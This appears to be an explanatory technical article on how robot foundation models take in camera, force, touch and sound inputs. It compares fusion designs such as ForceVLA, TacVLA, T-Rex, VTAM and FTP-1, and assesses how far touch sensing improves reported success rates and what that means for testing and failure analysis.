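# Multimodal input in robotics foundation models: what extra sensors mean for testing and failure analysis

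## Which sensors feed a robot foundation model, and why are there so many?

A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on varied data, that can control robots across many tasks, often after further training for a particular robot or job. It outputs movements, such as shifting the hand four millimetres forward, turning it slightly, or closing the gripper. In robotics, a policy is the trained function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next.

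Two families of policy matter here. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a vision-language model already trained on images and text. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) explains that engineers then adapt this pretrained "backbone" to output robot actions from images and an instruction. RT-2, an early example, wrote robot actions as text tokens, much as it would write a sentence. Later VLAs, such as π0 and its successor π0.5, generate continuous movements instead, and several of the systems below build on these two models. The second family, world-action models, predicts future observations, such as video or touch, as well as actions.

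Ordinary colour cameras are still the main input. *Sensing the Action* (2026), a survey of the sensors in VLAs, found that researchers often treat depth, touch and force as optional extras and mostly test on camera-centred benchmarks even when they describe a model as multimodal.

### One control cycle

*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) gives the standard formal description. At time *t* the policy π receives the current images *o*, the instruction *ℓ* and a window *S* of the robot's most recent readings of its own state, and it returns the next *H* actions:

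(a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}) = π(o_t, ℓ, S_t)

This short sequence is called an action chunk. The robot executes some or all of it before querying the model again. For example, in *Visible Touch* (2026), each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The policy predicts ten actions at a time and the robot executes ten per second, so a chunk covers one second of movement.

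A faster low-level controller carries out the chunk of actions. In *Wrench-ACT* (2026), the policy outputs a desired push and twist rather than a desired position, and it runs about 50 times a second. The robot's force controller runs 500 times a second and holds the latest command until a new one arrives. The sensors then deliver new readings and the cycle repeats.

Those fresh readings depend on what the robot has just done. Suppose the first chunk leaves a USB plug three millimetres to the left of its socket. The next wrist image shows the misaligned plug, the force sensor registers the plug pressing on the casing, and the policy must choose its next actions from these readings. If the training demonstrations contain few such moments, the policy is now under distribution shift, which means that the conditions it meets in use differ from those in its training data. Its actions are then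 likely to get progressively worse.

A robot's mistakes can affect its later inputs, because its actions change the objects it senses, such as a plug and socket. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since mislabelling one photograph does not alter the next. Chatbots have it to some extent because they build on their own earlier words, but physical changes can't be undone by deleting text. A policy's response to one recorded frame is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave. Testers need rollouts, which are individual attempts at a task by a policy, in simulation or on a real robot.

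### What each sensor measures, and what it misses

*DAM-VLA* (2026) shows how much the inputs can differ in size and rate. Its cameras record colour images 25 times a second (25 Hz), which the researchers resize to 256 × 256 pixels. The Franka robot arm supplies eight numbers at 100 Hz: seven joint positions and the state of the gripper. A third stream, also at 100 Hz, carries 14 numbers about force: seven estimates of the outside torque on each joint, six values for the overall push and twist at the hand, and the gripper's electric current.

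One of those images contains 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels in three colours), and one force reading contains 14. Each second, one camera delivers about 4.9 million numbers, while the force stream delivers 1,400.

The sensors also run at different rates. To line the streams up at 100 Hz, *DAM-VLA* repeats the latest image until a new one arrives, so each image serves for four steps and is 30 milliseconds old by the last of them. Other teams slow the fast stream down. *Never Too Late for Force* (2026) reduces more than 1,000 wrist-sensor readings a second to 10, to match the camera and the actions. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues against this. It puts typical cameras at 15 Hz and force sensors at 100 to 1,000 Hz, and says that matching everything to the slowest stream may discard the signs of an impact or a jam. At 10 Hz the readings are a tenth of a second apart, so a knock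 lasting 20 milliseconds can fall between two of them or barely show up in an average.

**Cameras and depth.** A scene camera watches the workspace from outside, while a wrist camera moves with the hand. Both show geometry, such as how far a plug is out of line or how deep it has gone in, but *Contact Harness* (2026) points out that neither can directly measure contact force. A depth camera adds a distance for each pixel, which helps to tell a small near object from a large far one. *Sensing the Action* reports that depth cameras often fail on transparent objects. Like colour cameras, they also can't see an object when the hand is in front of it.

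The **instruction** is usually one sentence that stays the same for the whole rollout. It gives the goal but not the robot's progress toward it.

**Proprioception** is the robot's measurement of its own state, such as joint angles, hand pose and gripper opening. It takes up very few numbers; *FAVLA* uses seven. These measurements do not locate objects, but they can indicate contact. If the arm's measured position differs from its reference position, something may be blocking it, and *Contact Harness* uses that difference as a cue.

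**Force and torque.** A force/torque sensor measures the total push and twist at one point on the robot, usually the wrist, as six numbers: three for force and three for torque. The word "total" is the catch. If several contacts apply forces f₁, f₂, … at positions r₁, r₂, … relative to the sensor, it reads

f = Σ fᵢ  and  τ = Σ rᵢ × fᵢ

and many different sets of contacts add up to the same six numbers. So the sensor shows how strongly the world is pushing on the hand and in which direction, but it cannot always show where. It can also miss the grip altogether. When two fingers squeeze an object between them, the equal and opposite forces on the fingers cancel, and the wrist reading barely changes however hard the squeeze.

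Some robots have no dedicated force sensor and estimate force from their joint torques. *ForceHarness* (2026) does this on a Franka FR3 arm. The estimate has an offset that filtering cannot remove, so the researchers have to calibrate for it. The calculation also becomes unreliable near certain arm postures, and the software then ends the attempt with a fault. "Force input" can therefore mean a sensor reading in one paper and an estimate from joint torques in another, and the two can fail in different ways.

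**Touch.** Tactile sensors measure contact across a surface, such as a fingertip. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) use three commercial kinds in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*. Piezoresistive pads change their electrical resistance under pressure. Magnetic sensors detect changes in a magnetic field as a soft skin deforms. Visuotactile sensors film the inside of a gel pad with a small camera.

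Touch sensors produce very different kinds of data. The magnetic sensor in *Modular Sensory Stream for Integrating Physical Feedback in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) yields 15 numbers, from five sensing units with three force directions each. The pad in *TacVLA* (2026) is a grid of 15 × 8 points. In NeoteAI's *OpenNeoData*, a downloadable dataset of robot recordings, each gel camera produces 640 × 360 video at 30 frames a second, or about 690,000 numbers a frame. The readings from all three change little until something touches the sensor, so they can't reveal an obstacle two centimetres away. Han and colleagues describe most taxels, the individual sensing points, as inactive most of the time.

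**Sound.** Microphones can pick up clicks, scrapes and vibrations. They are less common in these systems, and sometimes they are built into a touch sensor. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes one example, the Digit 360 fingertip, which combines images, audio, motion and pressure. A click may indicate that a connector has seated, but a single microphone cannot measure which way the connector is pushing back.

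| Input | Size of one reading | Rate | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene or wrist camera | 256 × 256 colour pixels (*DAM-VLA*) | 25 Hz | Contact force; anything behind the hand |
| Depth camera | One distance per pixel | Usually close to the colour camera's | Contact force; often, transparent objects |
| Instruction | Usually one sentence | Usually once per rollout | The current state of the scene |
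| Proprioception | 8 numbers (*DAM-VLA*) | 100 Hz | Where objects are |
| Wrist force/torque | 6 numbers (*Never Too Late for Force*) | Above 1,000 Hz before downsampling | Which contact caused the force; how hard the fingers squeeze |
| Touch | From 15 numbers (*Modular Sensory Stream*) to 640 × 360 video (NeoteAI) | 30 Hz for the gel cameras | Anything not touching the sensor |
| Sound | One value per microphone | Thousands of samples a second | Size and direction of a force |

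### Why cameras are not enough

In much of manipulation, the decisive moment comes when the robot's fingers have closed around an object and cover the spot it needs to see. According to Han and colleagues, vision then can't show how hard the robot is pressing, whether the grasp is slipping or what is happening under the finger. People similarly struggle to strike a match or button a shirt when sensation in their fingertips is blocked, although they can see perfectly well.

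Even an unobstructed view can be ambiguous. *通用大脑有了“手感”！蚂蚁灵波发布通用触觉模型，把“具身原生”推进到机器人指尖* (紫牛新闻, 2026), a Chinese news report on Han and colleagues' model, gives the example of a robot unscrewing a bottle. As the fingers turn, the cap may be coming loose, or the fingertips may be sliding around it. The two look alike on camera but call for different corrections. Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, and a dry glass can look much like a slightly oily one until somebody picks it up.

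Force and tactile sensors also measure different things. *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey by Shan, Zhou and colleagues of robot learning with both signals, describes force sensing as global information about the interaction and tactile sensing as local information, such as how pressure spreads over a fingertip. A robot wiping a board mainly needs force sensing, while tactile sensing matters more for a robot rolling a screw between its fingers.

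Whether a robot needs an extra sensor depends on the task, and many tasks don't require one. *FTP-1* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests in which π0.5, without touch input, lifted a bottle in 97 of 100 attempts but succeeded in only 16 of 100 on a task that required putting a bottle in place.

### Modalities and channels

A modality is a kind of signal, such as images, text, touch or force. An input channel is one stream into the model, so three cameras provide three channels of one modality.

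The number of sensor streams can differ a good deal from the number of modalities. A two-armed robot in *OpenNeoData* has seven video streams: one from a scene camera, two from wrist cameras and four from gel cameras in the grippers. All seven have the same resolution, frame rate and file format, but three are vision and four are touch, because the gel cameras record how a soft pad deforms and show nothing of the room.

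The number of input channels also doesn't equal the number of sensors. *FAVLA* has one six-axis force sensor but feeds the model two windows of its readings, a slower one for context and a fast one for the latest contact. The model in *Visible Touch* has three image slots, but only two receive camera images. The third is filled with zeros because the base model has a slot for a second wrist camera and this robot has one arm. *Visible Touch* also enters the gripper signal twice to match the format of earlier training data. In *SReWAM* (2026), a world-action model, the 14 numbers labeled "robot state" include one force/torque value from the gripper, so a reader who relied on the label would miss a force input.

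These details affect test planning because unplugging one physical sensor may disturb two channels, and blanking an unused slot tests nothing.

Sensor fusion combines several input channels to produce one estimate or action, but it does not create new modalities. Merging two camera views may reveal a hidden edge, for example, but it will not measure a force in newtons. The task determines what information the robot needs, and sensors must supply that information before fusion can combine it.

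### How robots differ from general AI models

Like robots, leading general models already take several kinds of input, including text, images and often sound. They can also use force data if someone builds the connection. In *Contact Harness*, a vision-language model requests the latest measurements from vision, force, touch or proprioception when it needs them. *ForceHarness* connects GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to a real arm without any robot-specific training of the models, and reports estimated force to them.

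Touch sensors have no common data format, whereas a model trained on photographs from some phones can use photographs from nearly any other. Each type of touch sensor has its own channels, layout, resolution and sampling rate, and Han and colleagues go as far as to write that a reading from one "means nothing to a model trained on another". Both they and Yuan and colleagues translate the readings into a common form before the shared part of the model processes them.

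Robot models and general models differ in timing only by degree. General models can also combine inputs that arrive at different rates, such as video and sound, but they can often wait for the whole clip. A robot in contact with an object has to act on whatever data has arrived so far. Even *ForceHarness*, which uses a general model, handles this in its own software, which sends the arm about 15 small steps a second. A separate guard program, running at a nominal 50 Hz, enforces hard limits because too much force can break the part, the sensor or the gripper.

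Zhu Xing, chief executive of Robbyant, the company behind Han and colleagues' model, told 紫牛新闻 that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have made robots better at reasoning and physical operation. He added that handling objects reliably in new situations would still depend largely on models built for robots. His company sells such models, so his forecast calls for some caution, but the shortage of contact data is a reasonable argument for it.

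### How much touch data exists

The amount of tactile training data has grown quickly from a low base. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that one earlier model, Sparsh, was trained on about 460,000 tactile images, and another, T3, on more than three million samples from 13 sensors. In October 2026, *TouchScale* (2026) reported 500 hours of human vision and touch data, the most recorded hours of any human dataset it compared. That same month, *Spark-0* (2026) introduced a 1,000-hour dataset collected with gloves that also fit on the robot's hand.

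The largest collections combine many sources or rely on people instead of robots. Yuan and colleagues trained their touch-based policy, FTP-1, on about 3,000 hours of demonstrations from 26 data sources and 21 sensors. Seven of the sensors produce images, five produce grids of readings and nine produce short lists of numbers. The last group includes force/torque signals, so the 21 "tactile" sensors cover more than touch in the strict sense. An even split would give about 140 hours per sensor.

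Han and colleagues trained their model, LingBot-Touch, on 4,983 hours of data in 464,431 episodes, averaging about 39 seconds each. People wearing sensor gloves supplied two thirds of the data, and operators remotely controlling robot hands supplied the rest. Glove data is cheaper to collect because no robot has to be present, but it therefore contains no robot actions. Each episode is labeled with one of 24 task categories, but not with how much force occurred, where it occurred, or when contact began.

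Five thousand hours of touch data is less than seven months of continuous recording, which is little for a sense that a robot may use every time it picks something up. Other researchers also cannot train on all of this data. Han and colleagues planned to release their trained models, code and a small set of sample recordings, and Yuan and colleagues promised to release their dataset later. *OpenNeoData* is available now, with more than 5,000 hours under a non-commercial licence, but all of its touch data come from gel cameras.

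Adding these totals together would overstate what a model can learn from them. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026), a review of camera-based touch, points out that raw tactile images rarely come with the gel's stiffness, the camera's calibration or the scale that converts deformation into force. Without those, the same bright patch could come from a light press on a soft gel or a hard press on a stiff one.

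## How does a model combine several sensor streams into one action?

Camera images and force readings differ so much in size that a model has to put them into a common form before it can use both. Most designs convert every input into lists of numbers of equal length, combine information across the lists, and decode the result into an action chunk. They differ mainly in where touch or force data enters the model. That choice affects how much a touch reading can change the robot's movement and how far the effects of a faulty reading can spread.

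### Encoders, tokens and attention

An encoder is a network that turns a raw input into one or more lists of numbers, or vectors, called tokens, for later layers to use. Image encoders first cut the picture into small squares, or patches, then output one token per patch. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image divides into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Text encoders output one token for each word or part of a word.

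Tokens exchange information through an operation known as attention. For each token, the network computes three further vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It updates a token by comparing that token's query with every key and averaging the values, with more weight on the closer matches:

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys. The weights add up to one, so putting more weight on a force token leaves less for the other tokens. The formula treats image and force tokens alike, so the network has to learn from its training data when to give force tokens weight. Engineers can also apply a mask, which sets the weight between chosen pairs of tokens to zero. A transformer is a stack of these attention layers, and after each layer a small network processes every token separately.

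### One image and one force reading, step by step

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ForceVLA*, added force to the existing model π0. Their robot has a scene camera, a wrist camera and an estimate of the outside push and twist at the tip of its tool. Suppose it is inserting a plug, and the plug has just hit the casing beside the socket. The model then goes through these steps:

1. An image encoder turns both pictures into patch tokens. The pretrained vision-language model processes these together with the tokens of the instruction and outputs N tokens of 2,048 numbers each.
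2. A single learned matrix converts the six force numbers into one more token, also 2,048 numbers long.
3. The model appends the force token to the other N and passes all N + 1 through an attention layer. Here the force reading meets the images for the first time.
4. A router sends each token to one of four small networks, the "experts", and adds the expert's output to the token.
5. The model shortens the tokens to 1,024 numbers and keeps the last H of them, one for each action in the chunk. It adds these, number by number, to tokens that represent the robot's own state and a draft of the actions.
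6. The action head refines the draft into H target positions for the tool, each with a gripper width.

The draft in step 5 starts out as random noise. The method for refining it is called flow matching, and most of the models below use it too. In training, the network receives a blend of a demonstrated action chunk A and random noise ε,

x_τ = (1 − τ)A + τε,

and learns to predict the direction from the demonstration to the noise, ε − A. In use, it starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and takes small steps the opposite way until τ = 0, where the noise is gone and an action chunk remains. The sensor tokens influence the predicted direction at every step. In the plug example, they should turn the same noise into a sideways correction instead of a harder push.

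Yu and colleagues also tried adding force before the vision-language model. They concluded that this disrupts the features the model learned from images and text, so they moved force to step 3. *FD-VLA* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding force this late limits how closely force, vision and robot state can interact. Both arguments are reasonable, and most of the other designs can be read as attempts to let these inputs interact early without disrupting the learned features.

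### Routing among experts

The router in step 4 computes a score for each expert and keeps only the top k. For a token x, the layer's output is

y(x) = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ its weight. Yu and colleagues use k = 1, so three of the four experts have no effect on a given token. The idea is that different experts can specialise in different signals or phases of a task, such as approaching a socket and pushing into it.

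Choosing a single expert creates a hard switch. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the force reading can move the token from one to the other, and the output can jump even though the contact changed smoothly. The router can also send most tokens to one expert. When Yu and colleagues ran the trained model on recorded episodes, one expert handled nearly half of the tokens in several tasks, while an even split would give it a quarter. They suggest that this expert may be a generalist that fuses signals, but also that training may have introduced a bias. Their count doesn't show how the model handles force, because only one token in each sequence comes from force and the rest come from images and text.

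The action head receives visual information from both the original vision-language model and the fused tokens, but it receives force information only from the fused tokens. It could therefore learn to produce plausible movements while making almost no use of force.

### Joining all tokens in one sequence

A simpler design puts touch tokens into the vision-language model's input, next to the images and words. *TacVLA* does this with its pressure pad. A small network converts the 120 pressure values into 36 tokens and adds fixed position codes, which preserve the layout of the pad. The full input is

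z = [image tokens, instruction and robot-state tokens, touch tokens],

and every token can draw on every other in every layer. A patch showing the gripper can take in pressure information early on, which is the close interaction that late fusion lacks.

Because tokens from one sensor can alter tokens from another, a fault in one sensor can also spread. If the pad's readings drift, its tokens can alter the image tokens in the first layer, which then alter other tokens. An engineer who inspected the model's internal image features might find them distorted even though both cameras had worked perfectly.

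Longer token sequences also require more computation, because attention compares every token with every other and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the token count. This becomes a concern for robot hands with many sensors. *DexTacWAM* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a head camera and ten touch-sensitive fingertips. Treating each as a separate view would take 3,168 tokens, so it merges the five fingertips of each hand into one view, which reduces the total to 864. Attention then needs about 13 times fewer comparisons, but the time to produce an action chunk falls only from 363 to 282 milliseconds because attention is only part of the model's computation. Merging can also lose contacts. On held-out recordings, the share of contacts recoverable from the touch features after merging was 89% of the share before it.

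### Admitting touch only on contact

A touch pad has little to report while the hand is moving through free air, but its tokens still compete for attention, and any noise in them still gets through. *TacVLA* therefore adds a gate. It counts the sensing points whose pressure pᵢ exceeds a threshold θ and declares contact when there are more than m of them:

c = 1 if #{i : pᵢ > θ} > m, and otherwise c = 0

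The model multiplies all 36 touch tokens by c and applies the same factor to the attention mask. The mask keeps the tokens out of the attention calculation, and the multiplication removes leftovers such as the position codes, which would otherwise remain even with no pressure. The tokens keep their places in the sequence, so its layout never changes.

Whether the policy receives touch information now depends on one yes-or-no decision, which can be wrong in either direction. Suppose m is five and the robot grips a thin card by its edge. The card might press hard on only four points, so the gate stays closed and the policy receives no touch information during a firm grasp. If the readings drift upward, the gate can open in mid-air and pass a false contact signal to the policy. A reading that hovers around the threshold could open and close the gate from one cycle to the next. The pad also covers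 only one finger and measures only pressure straight into its surface, so a bump against the other finger may not register.

The gate is much easier to interpret than learned attention weights, which helps with failure analysis. Its rule is fixed and its output, c, is a single bit, so engineers can log c and see afterwards whether touch was available.

### Letting touch rescale the image features

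Touch can also affect the model without adding any tokens. Morissette, Abyaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models*, present TacFiLM, which uses touch to adjust the image encoder itself. A pretrained touch encoder processes the picture from a gel camera in the fingertip, and the model averages the resulting patch features into one vector. For each layer of the image encoder, a small network turns that vector into two sets of numbers, γ and β, which modify the image features F:

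F′ = F ⊙ (1 + γ) + β

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. If one feature of an image patch has the value 2, with γ = 0.5 and β = −0.2, it becomes 2 × (1 + 0.5) − 0.2 = 2.8. Both γ and β start at zero, so at the beginning of training the image encoder works exactly as it did without touch input. Training moves them away from zero where that improves the actions.

Morissette and colleagues compare rescaling with two alternatives. The first adds touch tokens to the sequence, which makes it longer. The second is cross-attention, in which image tokens supply the queries and touch tokens supply the keys and values. Their version of cross-attention needs six extra blocks of layers after the image encoder. Rescaling takes less computation than either alternative because it needs only the small networks that produce γ and β.

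This method is also imprecise, because it applies the same γ and β to every patch in the image, including those that show the table or the wall. Averaging the touch features may discard where on the fingertip the contact occurred, so a plug tilted left may look much like one tilted right. A damaged gel pad would change the image features from the first layer onwards in both of TacFiLM's image encoders. Later layers receive no unmodified copy of the image, so a touch sensor fault could be mistaken for a camera fault.

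### A fast touch pathway beside a slow visual one

All the designs so far run the whole model whenever they need a new action chunk. Large vision-language models are slow, and a slip can happen well before a chunk finishes executing. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a slow pathway for images and language and a fast one for touch. It also calls these parts "experts", but each has a fixed job and there is no router.

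T-Rex divides the denoising itself. It uses ten steps to turn noise into a chunk of 16 actions. The slow pathway performs the first six, from τ = 1 to τ = 0.4, using the camera images and the instruction. It then stores the half-finished chunk along with its internal visual features. The touch expert performs the last four steps:

x₀.₄ = slow(noise; images, instruction), once per chunk
actions = fast(x₀.₄; stored visual features, current touch), four times per chunk

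The fast part runs before actions 0, 4, 8 and 12. Each time, it completes the same half-finished chunk again with new touch readings. This takes much less compute than a full run because only the touch expert runs. It has 0.62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 1.41 billion in each of the other two experts.

The model's touch input combines the current force, a map of how the fingertip has deformed, and a code for each finger's last 16 force readings. The code is chosen from a learned list of 64 typical patterns. Replacing the readings with a typical pattern suppresses noise and drift, but it can also hide an unusual event. The current force partly makes up for this because the model uses it directly.

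With too few slow steps, the touch expert receives a poor plan, but with too many, the plan is nearly complete and touch can hardly change it.

The stored visual features become outdated by design. If the robot executes 30 actions per second, the rate at which the researchers recorded their data, touch updates every 0.13 seconds, while the images are 0.4 seconds old by the last update. If somebody nudges the lock just after the slow pathway has run, all the remaining updates start from a plan aimed at the lock's old position. Touch may reveal that an expected contact hasn't happened, but not where the lock went.

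Niu and colleagues prepare the model for this by randomly shifting touch relative to vision by 0, 4, 8 or 12 steps during training. The normal schedule produces exactly these delays, so a longer one, perhaps from an overloaded computer, would be outside the training data. The software also makes the fast pathway wait for any slow run in progress, so that it doesn't read half-written results. A stalled vision model can therefore delay touch updates too.

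### Predicting future touch

In the next design, touch is also something for the model to predict. Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *VTAM*, start from a pretrained video model and treat the gel camera's picture as one more view, alongside two ordinary cameras. The same encoder compresses all three. In each of 28 layers, the tokens of each view first exchange information among themselves, and then all views exchange information together:

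Z̃ᵛ = SelfAttention(Zᵛ) for each view v = 1, 2, 3
Z = CrossViewAttention(Z̃¹, Z̃², Z̃³)

VTAM's training has two stages. First, a video model learns to predict the coming frames of all three views, which requires no labels. To predict how the gel will deform, it has to represent what the fingers are doing to the object. In the second stage, an action expert learns to use the video model's internal features while the video model continues to train. When the robot is working, VTAM runs the video model once, with noise in place of the future frames, and passes the resulting features to the action expert without generating any video.

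The action expert also has to predict a rough stand-in for force, which gives it a reason to use touch. Yuan and colleagues measure how each point u of the gel image has moved since a picture taken without contact, and average over the image:

f = (mean of u_x, mean of u_y, mean of ∇·u)

The first two numbers measure sideways dragging. The third measures how much the pattern spreads or shrinks, which tends to change with pressure. None of them is in newtons, but VTAM needs no force sensor to compute them.

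This stand-in doesn't register an object twisting about the centre of the gel image. Movements on opposite sides cancel and the pattern neither spreads nor shrinks, so all three numbers stay at zero however strong the twist. The gel image still shows the rotation, but predicting f doesn't require the model to represent it. The no-contact picture can also go out of date. If the gel wears or doesn't spring back fully, f is wrong from the start, and any training data recorded in that state would contain the error.

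In the reported tests, VTAM also reads touch once a second, although the robot executes 30 actions per second. If an object starts to slip 0.1 seconds after a reading, the policy gets no new touch data for another 0.9 seconds. Prediction can't fully make up for the missing data, because if the model predicts a secure grasp, its features will stay consistent with one until the next reading shows otherwise.

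### Predicting force so that no force sensor is needed

FD-VLA uses a force sensor during training and then does without it. Zhao and colleagues start with a learned query token. Through attention, it gathers information from the image and robot-state tokens and becomes a predicted force token, f_pred. Meanwhile, a small network encodes the real sensor reading as f_real. Training reduces the squared distance between the two,

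L = ‖f_pred − f_real‖²,

together with the usual error in the actions. Once the robot is in use, the model needs only f_pred, which joins the image, language and state tokens in the vision-language model.

A one-way attention mask protects what the vision-language model has already learned. Image and language tokens can attend only to each other. The state token can attend to both, and the force token can attend to all three. A bad force estimate therefore can't distort the image features, which it could do without the mask. The vision-language model's own parameters also stay fixed.

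Zhao and colleagues argue that force is closely tied to things the robot already measures. A soft object visibly deforms under load, and joint positions, velocities and torques change when the arm meets resistance. They add that real force signals contain noise and drift, which a prediction can smooth out. That seems right where the images and robot state do reveal the force, but sometimes they don't. Imagine that half of the demonstrations press an eraser lightly against a board and half press it firmly, and that the two look the same in every other input. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average,

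f_pred = E[f_real | images, robot state],

which lies halfway between the two cases and is correct for neither.

FD-VLA predicts its force token partly from the camera images, so the token isn't an independent check on the cameras. Covering a lens removes part of the view and part of the evidence for the force estimate. A test plan that counts the token as a separate sensor would overstate how much backup the robot has.

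### Fitting different sensors onto one hand

Each of these systems works with one set of sensors. Yuan and colleagues built FTP-1 to accept 21, which required a common format. They define 24 slots per hand, each holding one token. Slots 0 to 14 represent regions of the hand, such as the thumb tip; slots 15 to 20 hold force and torque readings from the wrist and fingers; and the last three are spare. A gripper with two touch pads fills the slots for the thumb tip and index fingertip, because it grasps roughly as those two fingers do.

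The readings take one of three routes to their slots:

- **Images from gel cameras** go through a three-layer transformer specific to that sensor, then a nine-layer one that all such sensors share. One summary token comes out.
- **Grids of pressure values** go through a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns across neighbouring points.
- **Short lists of numbers**, such as force and torque, go through a small general-purpose network.

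For the last two, the model first expands each number into a set of sine and cosine values, which makes small differences easier to detect. It then brings all the tokens to a similar scale and adds a learned code for the region and for left or right. A shared touch expert with 300 million parameters processes the result. To add a new kind of sensor, engineers train a new encoder for it and fine-tune the rest of the pretrained model.

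FTP-1 processes touch and vision separately until the action expert combines them. Touch tokens attend only to touch tokens, and image and language tokens only to each other, while action tokens attend to both groups and to themselves. As in FD-VLA, a touch fault can't corrupt the image features, but the model can't relate touch to vision before that stage. The team also tried more complex fusion, including routing among experts, but found no consistent benefit.

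The map of the hand can introduce errors. If a technician swaps the thumb and index fingertip cables, the model attributes the thumb's contact to the index finger. Checks on format or range would not catch this, because every token still has a valid format and arrives in a valid slot. The equivalence between hands is also approximate, since a flat gripper pad in the thumb slot can't move as a thumb does. Each region's sensor data is summarised in one token, whether it was a detailed gel image or six numbers, so fine detail may be lost before the model combines touch with vision.

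### When one signal swamps another

Converting every signal into tokens of equal length doesn't make them equal in size. One encoder may output numbers around 10 and another numbers around 1, simply because of how each was built. Attention is sensitive to this. Suppose an image token and a touch token match a query equally well, but the image token's key is ten times as large, so that their scores are 5 and 0.5. The exponential in the attention formula then gives the image token

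e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.99

of the weight and leaves 1% for touch. With keys of equal size, each would have received half. Large values also have more effect on the weighted average that follows, so scale can count twice.

The DexTacWAM team encountered this problem when it combined dense image features with sparse touch features. Its solution was to split the tokens by modality just before the action expert's attention and rescale each group separately:

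x̃ = [RMS(image tokens), RMS(touch tokens)]

RMS here means dividing by the root mean square, a measure of typical size, with no learned parameters. Yuan and colleagues report that without this step, training of DexTacWAM's action expert did not converge on a working solution, and the predicted actions failed to follow the demonstrated ones even on recorded data.

This result shows that a policy can fail because of the relative size of its internal numbers even when every sensor is working correctly. It comes from one system with one type of hand, so it doesn't prove that every model needs this step. FTP-1, for instance, normalises its touch tokens differently. Rescaling each token separately could also enlarge the faint signal from a finger that is touching nothing until it is as large as the signal from a firm grasp, amplifying sensor noise along with it.

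## Does adding touch or force sensing make robots succeed more often?

Adding touch or force sensing usually makes robots succeed more often on tasks that involve a lot of contact. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* reports that adding touch improved camera-only VLAs on a range of these tasks. The size of the gain is much less certain, because most teams run only 10 to 20 rollouts per task. Many teams also change the model's design along with its sensors, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the sensor.

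### Gains on real robots

ForceVLA averaged a 60.5% success rate across five real tasks, compared with 37.3% for a version of π0, the model it extends. Yu and colleagues report this in their abstract as a 23.2% improvement over π0-based baselines, but it is a gain of 23.2 percentage points, or a 62% relative increase. They trained ForceVLA on about 50 demonstrations per task. They tested it with 20 rollouts each of pressing a bottle pump, inserting a plug and inserting a USB drive, 15 of peeling a cucumber and 10 of wiping a whiteboard.

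It isn't clear whether the force sensor contributed to this gain. Yu and colleagues tested π0 without force data and with the six force values added to the robot-state input. They describe the 37.3% baseline as having no force feedback, but label it as the version with force. If the baseline had no force data, the gain combines the effects of the sensor and the new fusion layers; otherwise, it reflects only the better fusion. The samples are also small. ForceVLA's 80% on plug insertion is 16 successes in 20 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. In a later re-test, ForceVLA barely beat a newer baseline.

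VTAM's real-robot results come closer to isolating the effect of touch. Yuan and colleagues compared it with Genie Envisioner, a camera-only world-action model that starts from the same pretrained video model and follows the same training schedule. VTAM succeeded in 90% of 20 attempts to move a potato chip, 85% of 20 cucumber-peeling strokes and 95% of 40 attempts to wipe a whiteboard. Genie Envisioner succeeded in one of its 80 attempts. VTAM was additionally trained to predict a stand-in for force, but that task also depends on touch images.

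A gap that large is not due to chance, but the baselines were very weak. Even π0.5, a strong model on other tasks, moved only two chips in 20 attempts and failed every peeling and wiping attempt. The results show that touch helped this model a great deal after this training, but they don't rule out that a camera-only policy could do the tasks. The 20 peeling strokes all used the same spot on one cucumber, so they are not independent tests.

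Yuan and colleagues tested DexTacWAM on six real tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and moving a cherry tomato with tongs, with 20 rollouts per task. Its average score was 70.6, compared with 38.0 for the best baseline. These scores include partial credit on two of the tasks, so they are not pure success rates. On the four pass-or-fail tasks combined, DexTacWAM succeeded in 55 of 80 rollouts and the baseline in 24. The 95% confidence intervals for these success rates, 58% to 78% and 21% to 41%, do not overlap.

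That baseline, Reactive Diffusion Policy, also receives force readings from all ten fingertips, so the gap between 70.6 and 38.0 doesn't measure the value of touch. Genie Envisioner is again a fairer comparison, because it has the same number of parameters as DexTacWAM but uses only cameras. It scored 27.3. ViTacFormer, which also uses fingertip force readings, came last with 18.2, behind both camera-only models.

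### What DexTacWAM's fall from 74.7 to 26.6 means

Yuan and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They removed only the training task of predicting future touch, and kept the touch encoder, the training data and the design of the action expert. The action expert then received the encoded touch readings directly. On four of the six tasks, DexTacWAM's average score fell from 74.7 to 26.6. The robot still had all of its touch readings, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of removing touch.

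Genie Envisioner, a similar model that uses only cameras, averaged 22.3 on the same four tasks, only slightly below DexTacWAM without touch prediction. In this design, touch readings helped little unless the model also learned to predict touch.

Reactive Diffusion Policy averaged 42.0 on those four tasks without predicting touch, so the result doesn't show that every policy must predict it. The researchers didn't train a version of DexTacWAM without touch sensors, so the result also doesn't show how it would perform without them.

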